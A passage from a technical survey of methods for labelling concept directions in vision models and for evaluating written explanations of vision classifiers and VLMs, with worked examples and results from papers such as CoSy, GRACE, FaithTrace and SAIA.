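Some heads had a clear theme. The top sentences for one were about shapes, such as "An isosceles triangle", and those for others were about colours, places, letters or the number of objects. Other heads had no obvious theme. Projecting each head's contribution onto 60 sentence directions, and replacing the rest of the embedding with averages, lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 72.8%. The drop is small partly because a single head in this model can vary in only about 64 dimensions. Better evidence for the sentences is that they preserved more accuracy than random directions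 at every set size tested, from 10 to 60.

The labels also helped repair the waterbird problem. Gandelsman and colleagues read the sentences, marked the heads that represent places, and replaced those heads' contributions with their averages. Accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. The gain was much smaller in a larger model, from 37.2% to 43.3%. The repair changed whole heads, so it supports the labels for whole heads more than those for single directions. After the first sentence, TextSpan subtracts the earlier sentences from each new one and uses only the remainder, which may no longer have the full sentence's meaning.

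GRACE is a newer method that, like SpLiCE, rebuilds image embeddings from words. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that the modality gap makes it a mistake to demand that text embeddings add up exactly to an image embedding. GRACE works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between the image embedding and the text embedding of each concept in a vocabulary.
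2. Multiply each cosine by a number between 0 and 1 from a small trained network. This is meant to suppress redundant concepts such as synonyms.
3. Turn the results into non-negative weights w that add up to 1.
4. Compute the reconstruction (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …)Q, where tᵢ is the text embedding of concept i and Q is a learned rotation or reflection, which keeps the angles between concepts the same.

Training makes each reconstruction more similar to its own image's embedding than to those of other images. It also discourages reconstruction from changing the similarities between images. Other terms in the training loss favour using few concepts per image and similar concepts for images of the same category.

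To test GRACE, Peirone and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with the reconstructions and counted how many predictions stayed the same. On Food101, a set of food photographs that GRACE had not trained on, 67% did, compared with 52% for SpLiCE. On ImageNet, which GRACE had trained on, the figures were 60% and 51%. GRACE's words still leave out a lot of what CLIP uses, since ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.9% with the original embeddings to 48.0% with GRACE's reconstructions.

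Some of GRACE's labels are strange. The strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", and those for oscilloscopes included "ultrasound" and "casio g". Peirone and colleagues interpret such cases as biases, which is plausible for "tokyo". But an odd label may also reflect a gap in the vocabulary, because GRACE has to use related words when the vocabulary has no good word for an object.

### Scoring labels with generated images

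One way to check a label is to generate images from it and measure whether they activate the direction. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this in three steps:

1. Use the label as a prompt for an image generator.
2. Compute the neuron's activation for each generated image and for a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compute the AUC for telling the generated images from the control images by their activations.

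If the control activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the generated images have activations of 0.35 and 0.5, the generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Kopf and colleagues also measure the size of the difference by dividing the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation of the control activations, which gives 1.4 here.

They checked the method on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct label is the class name. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. This is an easy test, because the classes are mostly objects that an image generator can draw. Labels such as "white areas" are harder to turn into pictures, so they may score low because the generator drew them poorly.

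In the second-to-last layer of six models, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.78 to 0.95 on average and MILAN's scored 0.44 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. In a separate comparison on one network, FALCON also scored close to 0.5, although it did well in the user study. That comparison used randomly chosen neurons, whereas FALCON is designed for the minority that pass its first step. Still, people's preference for a label is not enough to show that the label predicts activations.

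The idea of contrast images has held up better. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) added contrast images to several labelling methods and found that this consistently improved activations on images generated from the labels. The AUC improved too, but less.

### From steering

A VLM can also describe a latent without seeing any photographs. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give the VLM a plain white image and steer its encoder at one layer, by adding a multiple of the latent's writing direction to the embedding of every patch:

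z → z + αdᵢ

They then ask the VLM to describe the highlighted element in one sentence and use the answer as the label. Kulkarni and colleagues had used a similar set-up to test latents that already had labels. Once the SAE is trained, this method can label a latent without searching through a collection of images.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried a combination of two routes, in which the VLM sees the five most activating images while its encoder is steered. They marked where the latent is active in these images, either by masking all other patches or by overlaying a heatmap. The VLMs were Gemma 3, whose encoder is a version of SigLIP, and InternVL3. These are the AUROC scores, which they calculated from generated images in the same way as CoSy's AUC:

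| Source of the label | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both, masked | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Both, heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst in every column, but adding it to the top images always helped. It is also useful as a check, because the labels from top images had a higher AUROC when they were more similar to the labels from steering. Steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

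A VLM might produce a reasonable-sounding description no matter what vector is added to the embedding. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the procedure for 1,000 latents, using random vectors of the same length and the directions of other latents. Labels from the correct directions had an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.439 for random vectors and 0.448 for other latents' directions, so the labels do contain information about the particular latent. The CLIP score, a common measure of how well a label fits the top images, was 0.186 for the correct directions and 0.179 for random vectors, so it barely distinguishes real labels from meaningless ones.

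These averages don't show that every label comes from its latent. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest Gemma 3 model the white image without any steering, it described a stylised bird in flight. If a latent has little effect on the VLM, its label might be this default answer, so a "bird" label from steering is somewhat suspect.

Labels from top images have a different problem, which Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. One latent was active on branches, but its top images also showed birds, and the VLM labelled it "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". The researchers examined the 300 latents whose steering and top-image labels differed most in how well they matched the active regions. With InternVL3, 125 of these latents got a label about the background from steering but a label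 about an animal from top images with heatmaps. The number was only 19 with masks, which hide the animal if the latent is not active on it. Combining steering with the images lowered these numbers only slightly, to 117 for heatmaps and 13 for masks.

We can't infer from this how common the error is, because the researchers selected latents on which the methods disagreed. Steering's count is zero by definition, since the count covers only latents that steering described as background.

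Heatmaps gave higher AUROCs than masks even though they led to far more of these errors. The scoring method may be partly responsible. An image generator prompted for a bird perched on a branch will also draw the branch, which activates the branch latent and gives the wrong label a high score.

### When a wrong label passes

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) score labels on real images instead. They take up to 100 images on which the latent is active and 100 on which it is not, and ask GPT-4.1 whether the label applies to each. Their semantic label quality (SLQ) metrics, such as the F1 score, measure how well the answers match the latent's activity, and guessing scores about 50%.

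One study used SLQ to compare ways of choosing the images from which a vision-language model writes a label for a latent. The latents came from sparse autoencoders trained on synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite pictures. Increasing the number of example images from 1 to 24 raised the average F1 score from 48% to 61% for faces, from 64% to 68% for slides and from 63% to 70% for satellite pictures. Adding random images on which the latent is inactive also helped in all three cases.

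For slides and satellite pictures, images with a wider range of activations worked best, and using only the most extreme images worked badly. A latent for pale staining, for example, may be most active on empty slides, which are pale but not typical of the concept. Pairs of generated images that differ only in the latent improved labels for faces, where glasses are easy to add or remove, but made labels worse for slides and satellite pictures, where it is often unclear what the image should look like without the concept. Even with the best settings, F1 scores averaged only about 67% to 71%.

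To validate SLQ, Meissen and colleagues applied it to 14 known attributes of the synthetic faces. The true names scored 88.2% on average and the generated labels 85.2%, which the researchers take as a sign that SLQ measures label quality well. However, the generated labels included "Dark/Black Lipstick" for red lipstick and "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for dark hair, so a set of labels can evidently contain serious errors and still average only three points below the true names.

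A label that is too broad can pass just as easily. Suppose a latent responds only to ripples on water, and its label is "water". The test uses 100 photographs with ripples and 100 random photographs on which the latent is inactive. Ten of the random photographs show a calm lake, and the other 90 show no water. GPT-4.1 correctly finds water in all 100 photographs with ripples and in the ten of calm lakes. Precision is 100/110 = 0.91 and recall is 1, so the label gets an F1 score of 0.95 despite being wrong about every calm lake. If all 100 photographs in the second group showed calm water, precision would fall to 0.5, the F1 score to 0.67, and accuracy to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

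The label "water" would probably pass CoSy too. If 80% of the images generated from it have ripples and outrank every control image, and the other 20% do no better than an average control image, the AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. CoSy gives even higher scores to labels that are too narrow. "Ripples around a swimming duck" would score 1, because every generated image has ripples. SLQ would show that this label is too narrow. If only ten of the 100 photographs with ripples include a duck, recall is 0.1 and the F1 score is 0.18.

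Meissen and colleagues derive a more general version of the problem. Let φ be the F1 score with which the latent tracks its true concept. Let c be the probability that the label applies when the true concept is present, and assume that the reverse probability is the same. If the latent's errors are unrelated to the label, then

F1 score of the label ≈ cφ

Suppose a latent tracks branches with φ = 0.95, and birds and branches appear together with c = 0.8. The label "bird" then scores 0.76. A latent that tracks birds, but less reliably, with φ = 0.76, would get the same score, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the two we have.

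Solving this requires images that separate the two concepts, such as birds in the sky and branches without birds, because more random images would contain the same correlation. FALCON uses similar contrast images to write the label, so testing the label on those same images would be circular. In the experiments of Meissen and colleagues, close negatives led to worse labels than random ones. However, the test images were not chosen for how closely the negatives resembled the positives, so the scores may barely reflect the finer distinctions that close negatives are meant to capture. Testing the same labels on close negatives, or on edited pairs like those in synCOCO, would show whether that is the reason.

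## Written explanations of what a vision model relies on

A written explanation states what drives the model's output, while even a correct label for a direction describes only what that direction responds to. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any photograph, even if it has no information about the classifier. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a convincing rationale is therefore evidence only that a model can write rationales, not that it has found the source of a decision.

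A few examples of a classifier's decisions aren't enough to explain it well. In *CAuSE* (2025), VLMs prompted with such examples gave unfaithful explanations on two of three datasets. On the third, the explanations were more faithful but very implausible. Researchers can learn more by examining a classifier's internal computation or running experiments on it. They can also ask a VLM to explain its own answers.

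### Explanations from a classifier's internals

Text-To-Concept, a method from 2023, fits a linear map from a classifier's embedding space to CLIP's and picks the descriptions closest to a photograph's mapped embedding. These descriptions say what is in the photograph, which may not be what the classifier used. For a photograph of a cat surrounded by cushions, the method produced "cushions".

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, tried to keep only the part of the embedding that matters for the prediction. Their method, TEXTER, has five steps:

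1. Rewrite the photograph's embedding with a TopK SAE.
2. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the class score, and keep the six largest contributors.
3. Generate a synthetic "concept image" that activates these six latents as strongly as possible.
4. Map the embedding of the concept image into CLIP's space.
5. Pick the closest descriptions from a list of 130. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 of these from the name of the class, and a VLM wrote the other 30 from the photograph.

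The second step uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient of the score along a straight path from zero to the actual activations and multiply the result by the activations. With a one-layer head, this simplifies to

contribution of latent i = aᵢ(w · dᵢ)

where aᵢ is the latent's activation, dᵢ its writing direction and w the head's weights for the class. A latent therefore needs to be active in the photograph and also affect the score. For the cat among the cushions, TEXTER produced "whisker spots".

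The concept image is useful only if it preserves what the classifier relied on. To check this, Yamauchi and colleagues fed concept images for 1,000 photographs back to the classifiers. A supervised vision transformer gave the concept image the same class as the photograph 99% of the time, compared with 11% when they used ordinary neurons instead of SAE latents. For a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the figure was lower with SAE latents (48%) than with neurons (79%). Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating a low figure as a warning that the explanations are unreliable. A high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an image optimised to activate six latents that favour "cat" will probably look like a cat to the classifier, whatever else it contains.

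The main comparison of the texts is circular, because it measures how well they match TEXTER's own concept images, which TEXTER used to choose its texts. On photographs with several objects, TEXTER's texts for ResNet-50 had a CLIP score of 0.227, compared with 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared texts with the original photographs on ImageNet, Text-To-Concept scored higher than TEXTER, at 0.317 to 0.311.

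A better test measures the classifier's response. Yamauchi and colleagues used a segmentation model, CLIPSeg, to find the region each description refers to. They then gradually deleted that region from the photograph, or inserted it into a blank image, and recorded the class score. TEXTER did best on both versions with all five classifiers, though the advantage was often small. With ResNet-50, the area under the score curve during deletion was 0.280 for TEXTER and 0.300 for random descriptions, where lower is better.

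Part of this advantage may come from naming the right object. The photographs often showed several objects, and the list of candidates covered every class the model had predicted. A description of the television will beat a description of the sofa in this test even if it names the wrong feature of the television. The test also can't distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern", as Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge, because both refer to nearly the same pixels.

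In a newer method, FaithTrace, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, dropped the concept image and measured the effect of each description on the class score directly. Let Wz + b be the linear map from the classifier's embedding z to CLIP's space. Let h be the mapped embedding and t the description's text embedding, both rescaled to length one, and let s = h · t be their cosine. The direction in the classifier's space that increases this cosine fastest is

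v = Wᵀ(t − sh) / ‖Wz + b‖

The influence of the description on class c is then

∇g_c(z) · v / ‖v‖

where g_c computes the class score. FaithTrace picks the descriptions with the largest positive influence from a list like TEXTER's. This is the same calculation as the sensitivity in TCAV, except that the direction comes from words instead of labelled photographs and can differ from one photograph to the next.

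With ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top description had a negative influence (it counted against the predicted class) for only 3.6% of photographs, compared with 25.4% for TEXTER, 39.0% for Text-To-Concept and 85.5% for random descriptions from the list. FaithTrace was almost certain to do best on this test because it chooses descriptions by the same influence that the test measures. Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the embeddings by 1% to 32% of their length, and FaithTrace's descriptions again had the largest effects. This shows that the influence extends beyond tiny steps, but both tests use the same text-derived directions, so any error in a direction affects both.

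The result for random descriptions suggests that such errors occur. Language models had identified these descriptions as typical of the class, yet most of them seemed to count against it. One possible cause is the modality gap. Moving an image embedding towards any text also moves it towards the region of CLIP's space where texts lie, and this shift, which is common to all texts, may lower the class score. Subtracting the average embeddings would reduce the problem, but FaithTrace's formula doesn't do this. If this is the cause, the ranking of descriptions may still be useful, but a negative influence doesn't necessarily mean that a description counts against the class.

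FaithTrace can also produce a plausible but false explanation because influence does not measure how much of a feature the photograph contains. Suppose a head's weights for "waterbird" are 0.5 for water and 1 for bird shape, and a duck on a lawn has the embedding (0, 1). Moving the embedding along the water direction would raise the score, so "water in the background" has a positive influence even though water contributed nothing to this photograph's score. TEXTER's contribution formula avoids this error by multiplying the effect by the activation.

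In one of Yamauchi and colleagues' examples, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so this is a sensible hypothesis. Confirming it would require replacing the background and checking whether the classifier still predicts a heron.

### Explanations from experiments

An agent can run such experiments without access to the classifier's internals. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that forms hypotheses about a vision model and tests them on images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a stage in which the agent, called SAIA, checks its conclusion and starts again if the check fails. SAIA uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It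 can look up the highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, generate and edit images, and measure the classifier's score for each.

Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a model that detects suits. SAIA first tested black suits and then corporate settings, and concluded that the model relied on corporate settings. To check this, a separate copy of the language model wrote twenty prompts for an image generator, ten for images that should score high if the conclusion was right and ten for images that should score low. Some of the generated suits in corporate settings scored low and some elsewhere scored high, so SAIA went back to testing. It eventually found that the model gave higher scores to suits worn by men. SAIA can go through ten rounds, at a total cost of about $3, but usually stops after two to four.

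To find out how often the conclusions are right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 kinds. Some models depend on the colour or material of an object. Others depend on its setting, on its state (such as whether an umbrella is open), or on the age or gender of the person using it. Each model combines two existing networks. An object detector, Grounding DINO, computes a score O for the object, and a second network checks for the attribute. The second network is SigLIP, or a face classifier called FairFace for age and gender. The output is

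- O if the object and the attribute are both present
- (1 − α)O if only the object is present
- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent

A higher α therefore means a stronger dependency. If O is 0.8, a missing attribute lowers the score to 0.4 at α = 0.5 and to 0.08 at α = 0.9. The paper is ambiguous about this. Its main text calls α the factor that multiplies the score, which would make α = 0.9 a weak dependency, but also says that higher values simulate stronger reliance. The appendix labels α = 1 as no discount but then describes accuracy collapsing when α exceeds 0.5. The formula above comes from the researchers' poster and fits their results, in which the dependencies were easier to detect at 0.9 than at 0.5.

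The dependency lies in a rule that joins two networks. This does not hinder a method that uses only inputs and outputs, but it is less clear whether such models can also be used to test concept directions.

Li and colleagues evaluate a description with a predictiveness score, which resembles SAIA's own check. They generate ten images that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, and count how many do. If eight of the first ten score high and nine of the others score low, the predictiveness is 17/20 = 0.85. They compared SAIA with three baselines:

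- a method in the style of MILAN, which describes the highest-scoring photographs and runs no experiments
- a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA, but without the stage that checks the conclusion
- ten such agents, from which the researchers picked the description with the highest predictiveness

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and exceeded all three baselines at both strengths of dependency. The baseline with ten agents is the most informative comparison because it also selects descriptions by predictiveness. SAIA's advantage over it suggests that revising a conclusion helps more than making several attempts.

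A description, like a label for a direction, can make correct predictions and still be wrong. If a bird detector depends on a beach, most images generated from the description "relies on the sea" will show a beach too. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the true dependency. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the baseline, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA's advantage was smaller at α = 0.5. The lead is modest, and the comparison doesn't measure how often either description was correct.

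SAIA did much better than the MAIA-style agent on five additional models that required an object to have two attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of these models, and the MAIA-style agent in none. In another five models, where either attribute was enough, SAIA identified both in only one, and the MAIA-style agent again in none. Each group has just five models, but the difference between SAIA's two results makes sense. If either wood or a beach is enough, replacing the wood of a bench on a beach leaves the score unchanged, so the experiment seems to rule out wood.

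Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly in the "either" case because it stopped after finding one attribute. This can't be the whole explanation, since SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five models. In one of these experiments, it concluded that a bench detector responded more strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings, when the detector actually depended on wood or a beach. The description is plausible, and many benches that fit it are wooden.

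Li and colleagues found that SAIA also had more difficulty describing models that reverse common associations, such as a tie detector that prefers ties worn by women. Its descriptions of these models improved over the rounds but were less predictive, probably because the language model starts with the usual associations and the image generator shares them. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man, so the agent had to request a woman explicitly to discover the dependency.

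SAIA also produced descriptions of two models without planted dependencies, CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector used here for driving scenes. Li and colleagues checked five of these descriptions on real photographs with and without the relevant attribute:

| Model and object | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
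| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All the differences have the predicted sign. On real photographs, they are smaller for CLIP, nearly disappearing for wine glasses, and larger for YOLOv8. Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so part of the gap for pedestrians could come from something else, such as their size in the picture.

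The wording of an explanation can also go beyond what the experiments show. SAIA's description of CLIP's response to teachers refers to "authority signals in conventional classroom settings". Higher scores for teachers in classrooms support the part about classrooms, but not the idea that CLIP responds to authority.

### A VLM's account of its own answer

One can ask a VLM why it gave an answer, but the explanation may have no support in the image. *SpatiaLab* (2026) gives the example of a VLM explaining a tilted shelf by an earthquake, and attributes such errors to training that rewards fluent text more than text tied to the image. Even an explanation that describes the image correctly may not describe what the VLM used. If the explanation comes after the answer, it can't have produced it. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026)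 therefore compares this order with one in which the explanation comes first, and treats large differences as a sign that the explanations are not part of how the model decides. Small differences would not prove that they are, since the answer may not depend on the explanation even when the explanation comes first.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test explanations by editing the picture:

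1. Ask the VLM a question about an image, and then ask for the most important visual feature behind its answer.
2. Have a language model extract that feature and write an instruction for changing it.
3. Edit the image with an image-editing model.
4. Ask the VLM the same question about the edited image, again with an explanation.
5. Have a language model judge whether the new answer fits the edit, and whether the new explanation reflects it. The explanation passes only if both do.

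For example, a VLM answered that a photograph showed rugby and cited the oval ball. After the editing model replaced the ball with a round football, the VLM still answered "rugby" and cited an oval ball. Both explanations sounded plausible, but the second was false.

On 120 images and questions, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 44% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pixtral, InternVL3 and Qwen 2.5 VL scored between 50% and 56%. These figures depend heavily on which language model writes the edits and judges the answers. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67% to 56%, a drop about as large as its original lead over the next-best models. Changing the image editor made less difference.

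The test can reject a faithful explanation. One example edit in the researchers' instructions replaces a doctor's stethoscope with headphones. If the person still wears a white coat, "doctor" remains a reasonable answer, even if the VLM did rely on the stethoscope in the original image. The judge's instructions treat an unchanged answer as a sign of inconsistency, so the judge may well reject the explanation. The judge is also given only the editing instruction, not the edited image, so a failed edit counts against the VLM.

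An unfaithful explanation can also pass the test. In another example, a VLM dated a street scene to the 1950s and cited the cars. When the editing model replaced them with 1990s cars, the VLM changed its answer to the 1990s, so it can use cars to date a picture. But it may have dated the original by its faded colours and mentioned the cars because they were the obvious thing to mention.

A later paper on the method, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), addresses some of these problems. It uses verified edits and does not require every edit to change the answer. When an edit should change the answer and the answer changes as expected, the paper counts this as evidence that the model depends on the edited feature.

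An explanation about a whole input, rather than a feature, can be tested without editing images. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether VLMs can accurately report how much they depend on each of two inputs, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. They gave a VLM one input and asked for its answer, the answer it would give if it also had the other input, and whether the input it had was sufficient. They then supplied both inputs and compared the actual answer with the prediction.

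They tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. One was to name the genres of 300 films. Two were mathematical problems that the VLM could receive as text, as a picture or as both, with the same information in each. The fourth consisted of 55 questions about driving scenes, for which the researchers divided six camera views into two sets. These are the medians across models and available inputs:

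| Task | Predicted to change | Actually changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and available input. In the other two, no answers changed. When a VLM called its input insufficient, it was usually right. On films, the answer then changed in a median of 77.6% of cases. But VLMs had given this warning for only 13.9% of the films on which their answer changed.

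Part of the gap between predicted and actual changes comes from the experiment's design. The prompt told the VLMs that repeating the current answer was expected if the other input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this hint for two models, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Asking for a self-report also changed some answers when the inputs stayed the same. The gap remained large when the researchers used the same prompt format before and after restoring the input, and at least 60.6% of film answers changed. They also counted any difference in the list of genres as a change, but a more lenient rule still gave a change rate of 62.9%. Most models ran without extended reasoning, but two small models showed nearly the same gap when rerun with it.

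The researchers also gave the VLMs both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone. For films, the VLMs' responses indicated that the text alone would have been enough and the poster alone would not in 48.8% of cases, but this was true in only 25.5%. The responses indicated that neither input alone would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, but the true figure was 38.0%.

The mathematical problems show how such a claim can be plausible but false. On the network problems, the VLMs' written explanations included the claim that either the text or the picture would have been enough in 88.3% of cases. This is plausible because both contain the same information. But each input alone led to the same answer as both together in only 54.6% of cases, since the VLMs don't read pictures and text equally well.

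The results on the driving questions support the same conclusion. Annotators had marked which camera view contained the evidence for each answer. When a VLM's account named a single set of views, it was the set with the evidence 97.3% of the time. When only one set of views reproduced the VLM's answer, it was the set with the evidence 86.9% of the time. The accounts therefore matched the location of the evidence better than the VLMs' behaviour did. One explanation is that a VLM asked what it relied on infers which input should matter. Its account would then be faithful when it uses the right evidence and misleading when it relies on a shortcut.

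## Concept directions and written explanations compared

A concept direction gives every image a number, while a written explanation makes a claim about the model in a sentence. Three arguments for preferring one form over the other each have a weak step: that directions are better because they are closer to the model's computation, that sentences are better because people can act on them, and that putting a direction into words loses too much of it. The choice also depends on what one wants to describe, because some facts about a classifier are easy to express in one form and hard to express in the other.

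### What each form can express

Suppose the waterbird classifier's head uses the amount of water in a photograph, u, and how clearly it shows webbed feet, f:

score = u + f − 0.5

A positive score means "waterbird". If u and f are always 0 or 1, the classifier follows the rule "water or webbed feet". With a constant of −1.5 instead, the rule is "water and webbed feet". Both classifiers use the same directions with the same weights, so one needs to know the constant as well as the directions to tell AND from OR.

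The formula with its threshold is more precise than the sentence. A photograph with u = 0.3 and f = 0.3 scores 0.1, so the classifier predicts a waterbird. Someone who read "water or webbed feet" would probably expect a landbird, since the photograph shows little of either.

The formula can also handle exceptions. If t is the amount of trees, u + f − 2t − 0.5 gives "water or webbed feet, unless there are trees". But no weights and threshold can express "water or webbed feet, but not both". With weights p and q and a threshold θ, water alone and feet alone would each have to score above the threshold (p > θ and q > θ), while both together and neither would have to score at or below it (p + q ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ). If p and q each exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ since θ is not negative, so the conditions contradict each other. A network can still compute this rule in its nonlinear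 layers, and a short sentence can express it. Discovering a rule is harder than stating it, and SAIA missed most of the rules in which either of two attributes was enough.

Directions are more useful than sentences for concepts without names, because an experimenter can measure and remove a direction for one particular pattern of ripples before anyone has a word for it. But a written explanation can give context and purpose that are not in the embedding. For example, the classifier may have learned to use water because people photograph ducks on lakes, and this may matter because a conservation group wants to count ducks on farmland.

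Lists of concepts capture relations between objects poorly, at least with current labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) label their training images with an object detector, OWLv2. They tested it on 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", where only one phrase in each pair was true of the image. The detector accepted the false phrase 97% of the time and ranked the true one higher in only 54% of pairs. GPT-4o, which had helped write the phrases, scored 83%. This is a limit of the labels rather than of directions, since an embedding may well distinguish the two scenes.

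### Are directions more faithful?

The argument for directions runs as follows:

1. The model computes its output from the embedding, and a direction is a vector in the same space.
2. One can therefore measure a direction's effect on the output, and with a one-layer head one can calculate it exactly.
3. A sentence comes from a person or a second model, either of which can be wrong about the first model.

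A direction is a more faithful description than a written explanation, although being able to measure its effect doesn't mean it has one. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives an example, using pictures of synthetic robots and a classifier whose list of concepts omitted foot shape. A probe trained on the embeddings of robots with new types of feet recovered the foot shape with 99% accuracy, yet the classifier made little use of it. A probe trained on the familiar types was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, so the information was apparently in a form that did not carry over from the training robots.

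Defenders of concept directions can reply that one should test whether a model uses them. Shi and colleagues do this with MM-CBM, their concept bottleneck model built on CLIP. For each class, it multiplies each named concept's strength in the image by its strength in the class text, then adds the five largest products to get the class score. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.7%. Keeping only the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction gave 79.2%, while keeping three random contributing concepts gave 54.9%. Removing the top three lowered accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 47.8% when three random ones were removed.

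These numbers confirm that the listed concepts drive the score, which was nearly certain in advance because the score is their sum. They don't show that the names are right. In a separate check of 60 bird concepts, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a concept's name, a group of images with high activations and a random group. GPT-4o matched the name to the high-activation group 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the names probably fit loosely.

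The explanations also describe MM-CBM, not the CLIP model it replaces. On ImageNet, MM-CBM is about as accurate as CLIP once each has a trained final stage (81.9% and 83.9%). But without training on the bird dataset, MM-CBM classifies birds with 36.3% accuracy and CLIP with 62.3%, so an explanation of one model may be of little help in understanding the other.

### When the names don't matter

A classifier can work well on directions whose names are meaningless. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, water u and bird shape s, and someone picks the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1) at random and calls them "beak" and "feathers". Their readings are r₁ = u + 2s and r₂ = 3u + s. A classifier trained on these readings can recover the exact amount of water, because

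(2r₂ − r₁) / 5 = u

Its explanations would mention only beaks and feathers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove the general result that if all embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random directions are normally enough to reconstruct them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, classifiers built on named concepts were only marginally more accurate than those built on the same number of random directions.

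The researchers then used artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew the true concepts. They learned concept directions from different sources and trained a classifier on the resulting concept scores. For comparison, they also applied a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right:

| Source of the concept directions | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
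|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the same kind, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Same kind, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Same kind, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Same kind, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so we can't learn anything about the concepts from its accuracy. The 85% for Grounding DINO is also misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one image, and a direction that rarely detects anything can still be right most of the time.

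Random label errors did little harm because they cancel out. For the types of classifier they consider, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that training on imperfect labels still finds the right direction if

average of (given label − true label) × z = 0

where z is the embedding. Systematic errors break this condition. If a VLM labels every photograph of water "boat", its errors all occur on embeddings that contain water, and training produces a water direction called "boat". In the waterbird classifier, such a direction might be a real cause of the prediction, and the explanation "there is a boat" would still be false.

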